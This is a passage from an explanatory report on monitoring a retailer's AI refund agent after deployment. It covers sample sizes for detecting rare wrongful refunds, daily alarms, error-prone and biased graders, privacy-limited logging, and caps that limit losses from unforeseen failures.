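Suppose the retailer changes its prompt and wants to know whether wrongful refunds have risen from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of refund conversations. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of that size (80 per cent power), and no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The number of conversations needed before the change, and again after it, is approximately

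n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ is 0.001 and p₂ is 0.002. The value 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The result is about 23,500 conversations in each period. If the retailer grades 1,000 a day, it needs over three weeks of results from before the change and as many from after it.

The number is large because failures are rare. In 23,500 conversations, the retailer would expect about 24 wrongful refunds before the change and 47 after it. By chance alone, the difference between two such counts varies by about 8, the square root of their sum. The expected difference of 23.5 is 2.8 times that, just enough to meet both requirements.

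| Change in failure rate | Conversations in each period | Days at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 2 to 3 |
| 0.1% to 0.5% | 2,900 | 3 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 | 235 |

A limited release is therefore better at catching large problems than small ones. If the full service gets 20,000 refund requests a day, a release to 2 per cent of customers gets 400. At that rate, it would take 59 days to collect the 23,500 requests needed to reliably detect a doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Two weeks would provide 5,600 requests, enough to reliably detect a rise from 0.1 to about 0.35 per cent.

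The retailer can shorten the wait by collecting more data before the change. If it already knows the old rate almost exactly, it needs only about 9,900 conversations after the change, or 25 days of the limited release. It should also keep the old version running for the other customers during those days, because if it only compares November with December, Christmas shopping could cause the difference.

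Live tests that are large enough for common outcomes can be far too small for rare ones. Nubank's test of its new model used about 8,400 observations to measure the share of sessions that needed no human. Even with that many observations in each group, the test would have had only about a 39 per cent chance of detecting a failure whose rate doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

The slow comparison also needs a quick alarm, which goes off when a day's sample of 1,000 contains five or more wrongful refunds. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a sample contains one on average, and chance sets off the alarm about once every nine months. If the rate jumps to 1 per cent, the alarm has a 97 per cent chance of going off on the first day. If the rate only doubles, the alarm will take about 19 days on average. Repeating the slower statistical test every day until it gives a positive result would raise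 the chance of a false alarm from 5 to roughly 25 per cent over 20 days, so staff should run it daily only if they use a method designed for repeated checks.

Comparing rates is impractical for rare, severe failures, because detecting a rise from one data leak per million conversations to two would take about 23.5 million conversations in each period. Lin and colleagues describe the same problem with driverless cars, which must drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in severe outcomes. The retailer should therefore treat a single leak as a reason to pause and investigate. Before any leak occurs, it has to rely on red-teaming and on limits outside the model, such as a database that gives the agent only the current customer's records.

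### Graders that make mistakes

The calculation assumes that every grade is right. Software can reliably check some things, such as whether a refund exceeded €50. The example refund test in Anthropic's guide checks the final state of the refund record, what the agent told the customer, and that the agent verified the customer's identity. But the example allows at most ten turns, so the retailer would need a higher limit for long disputes.

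Other questions need judgement, such as whether a customer's description of a damaged coat justified a refund. Suppose a language model grades these conversations, catching 90 per cent of wrongful refunds and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of correctly handled conversations. If 0.1 per cent of conversations end in a wrongful refund, the model will flag about 11 in 1,000, and only about one of those will be a real failure. If the rate of wrongful refunds doubles, the share of conversations flagged rises only from 1.09 to 1.18 per cent. Detecting that increase would take about 222,000 conversations in each period, instead of the 23,500 needed if the grader made no errors.

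Human review can solve most of this problem. If staff check the 11 flagged conversations each day and correctly dismiss the false alarms, the retailer needs only about 26,000 conversations. At five minutes per conversation, checking the flagged ones takes less than an hour a day, while reading all 1,000 would take 83 hours. The retailer also has to estimate how many failures the grader misses. A random sample of unflagged conversations would contain very few missed failures, so planting 100 known failures and counting how many the grader finds works better.

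A grader can also be systematically biased. *ToolTurns* (2026) had a language model score simulated users and a reference set of dialogues. The simulated users averaged 0.851 and the reference set 0.772, partly because the scoring rules rewarded long conversations with many follow-up messages. On the two measures least affected by length, the scores differed by at most 0.03. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* warns that automated graders may also favour wordy answers and output from their own model.

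Mistakes in the scoring rules can be just as serious. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42 per cent on the CORE-Bench benchmark. One rule rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed several problems and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95 per cent.

Human graders are also an imperfect standard. According to the health framework, two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30 to 40 per cent or more. The retailer could have two experienced employees grade the same 100 conversations. If the employees often disagree about whether a refund was justified, the retailer should clarify the rules before using a model to apply them.

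### Cost and privacy

The plan is too much work for a team of three, but parts of it take little effort. Software can run the core cases after every change, and logging version numbers takes almost no work. The team can save tests with outside fraud specialists and long disputes for larger changes. It could also start with a lower refund limit to reduce the harm a missed failure can do.

The advice to record everything from the start conflicts with privacy. Schwartz and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, keeping the monitoring in proportion to its purpose, and not using the data for anything else. The retailer could log the amount, language, length, version and outcome of every refund conversation and keep the full text only for graded samples and incidents. It could delete the text after, say, 90 days unless a dispute is still open. This will make some later investigations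 impossible, so the team should decide in advance which questions it most needs to answer.

### Phases that nobody has listed

A critic could object that planning by phase repeats the original mistake, because the developer still has to imagine each phase. The retailer might plan for new countries and languages but not think of customers who send their own AI agents to argue for refunds, in which case its matrix would have no row for them.

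The objection is correct, but some safeguards work without knowing the cause of a failure. A refund tool that stops after paying €20,000 in a day limits the retailer's loss whether the claims come from a faulty prompt or from customers' agents. The monthly comparison between tests and use might also reveal an unusual number of fast, perfectly worded replies. Schwartz and colleagues similarly recommend that monitoring include exploratory signals as well as the risks a team has already identified.

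The retailer can also track the share of conversations that fit none of its categories. If this rises from 2 to 5 per cent, staff should read a sample and decide whether the matrix needs a new row. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends stating which risks a benchmark leaves out and what it assumes about deployment. The retailer might assume, for example, that every customer is a person. The duty manager can check assumptions that are written down, but this will not catch any that nobody realised they were making.
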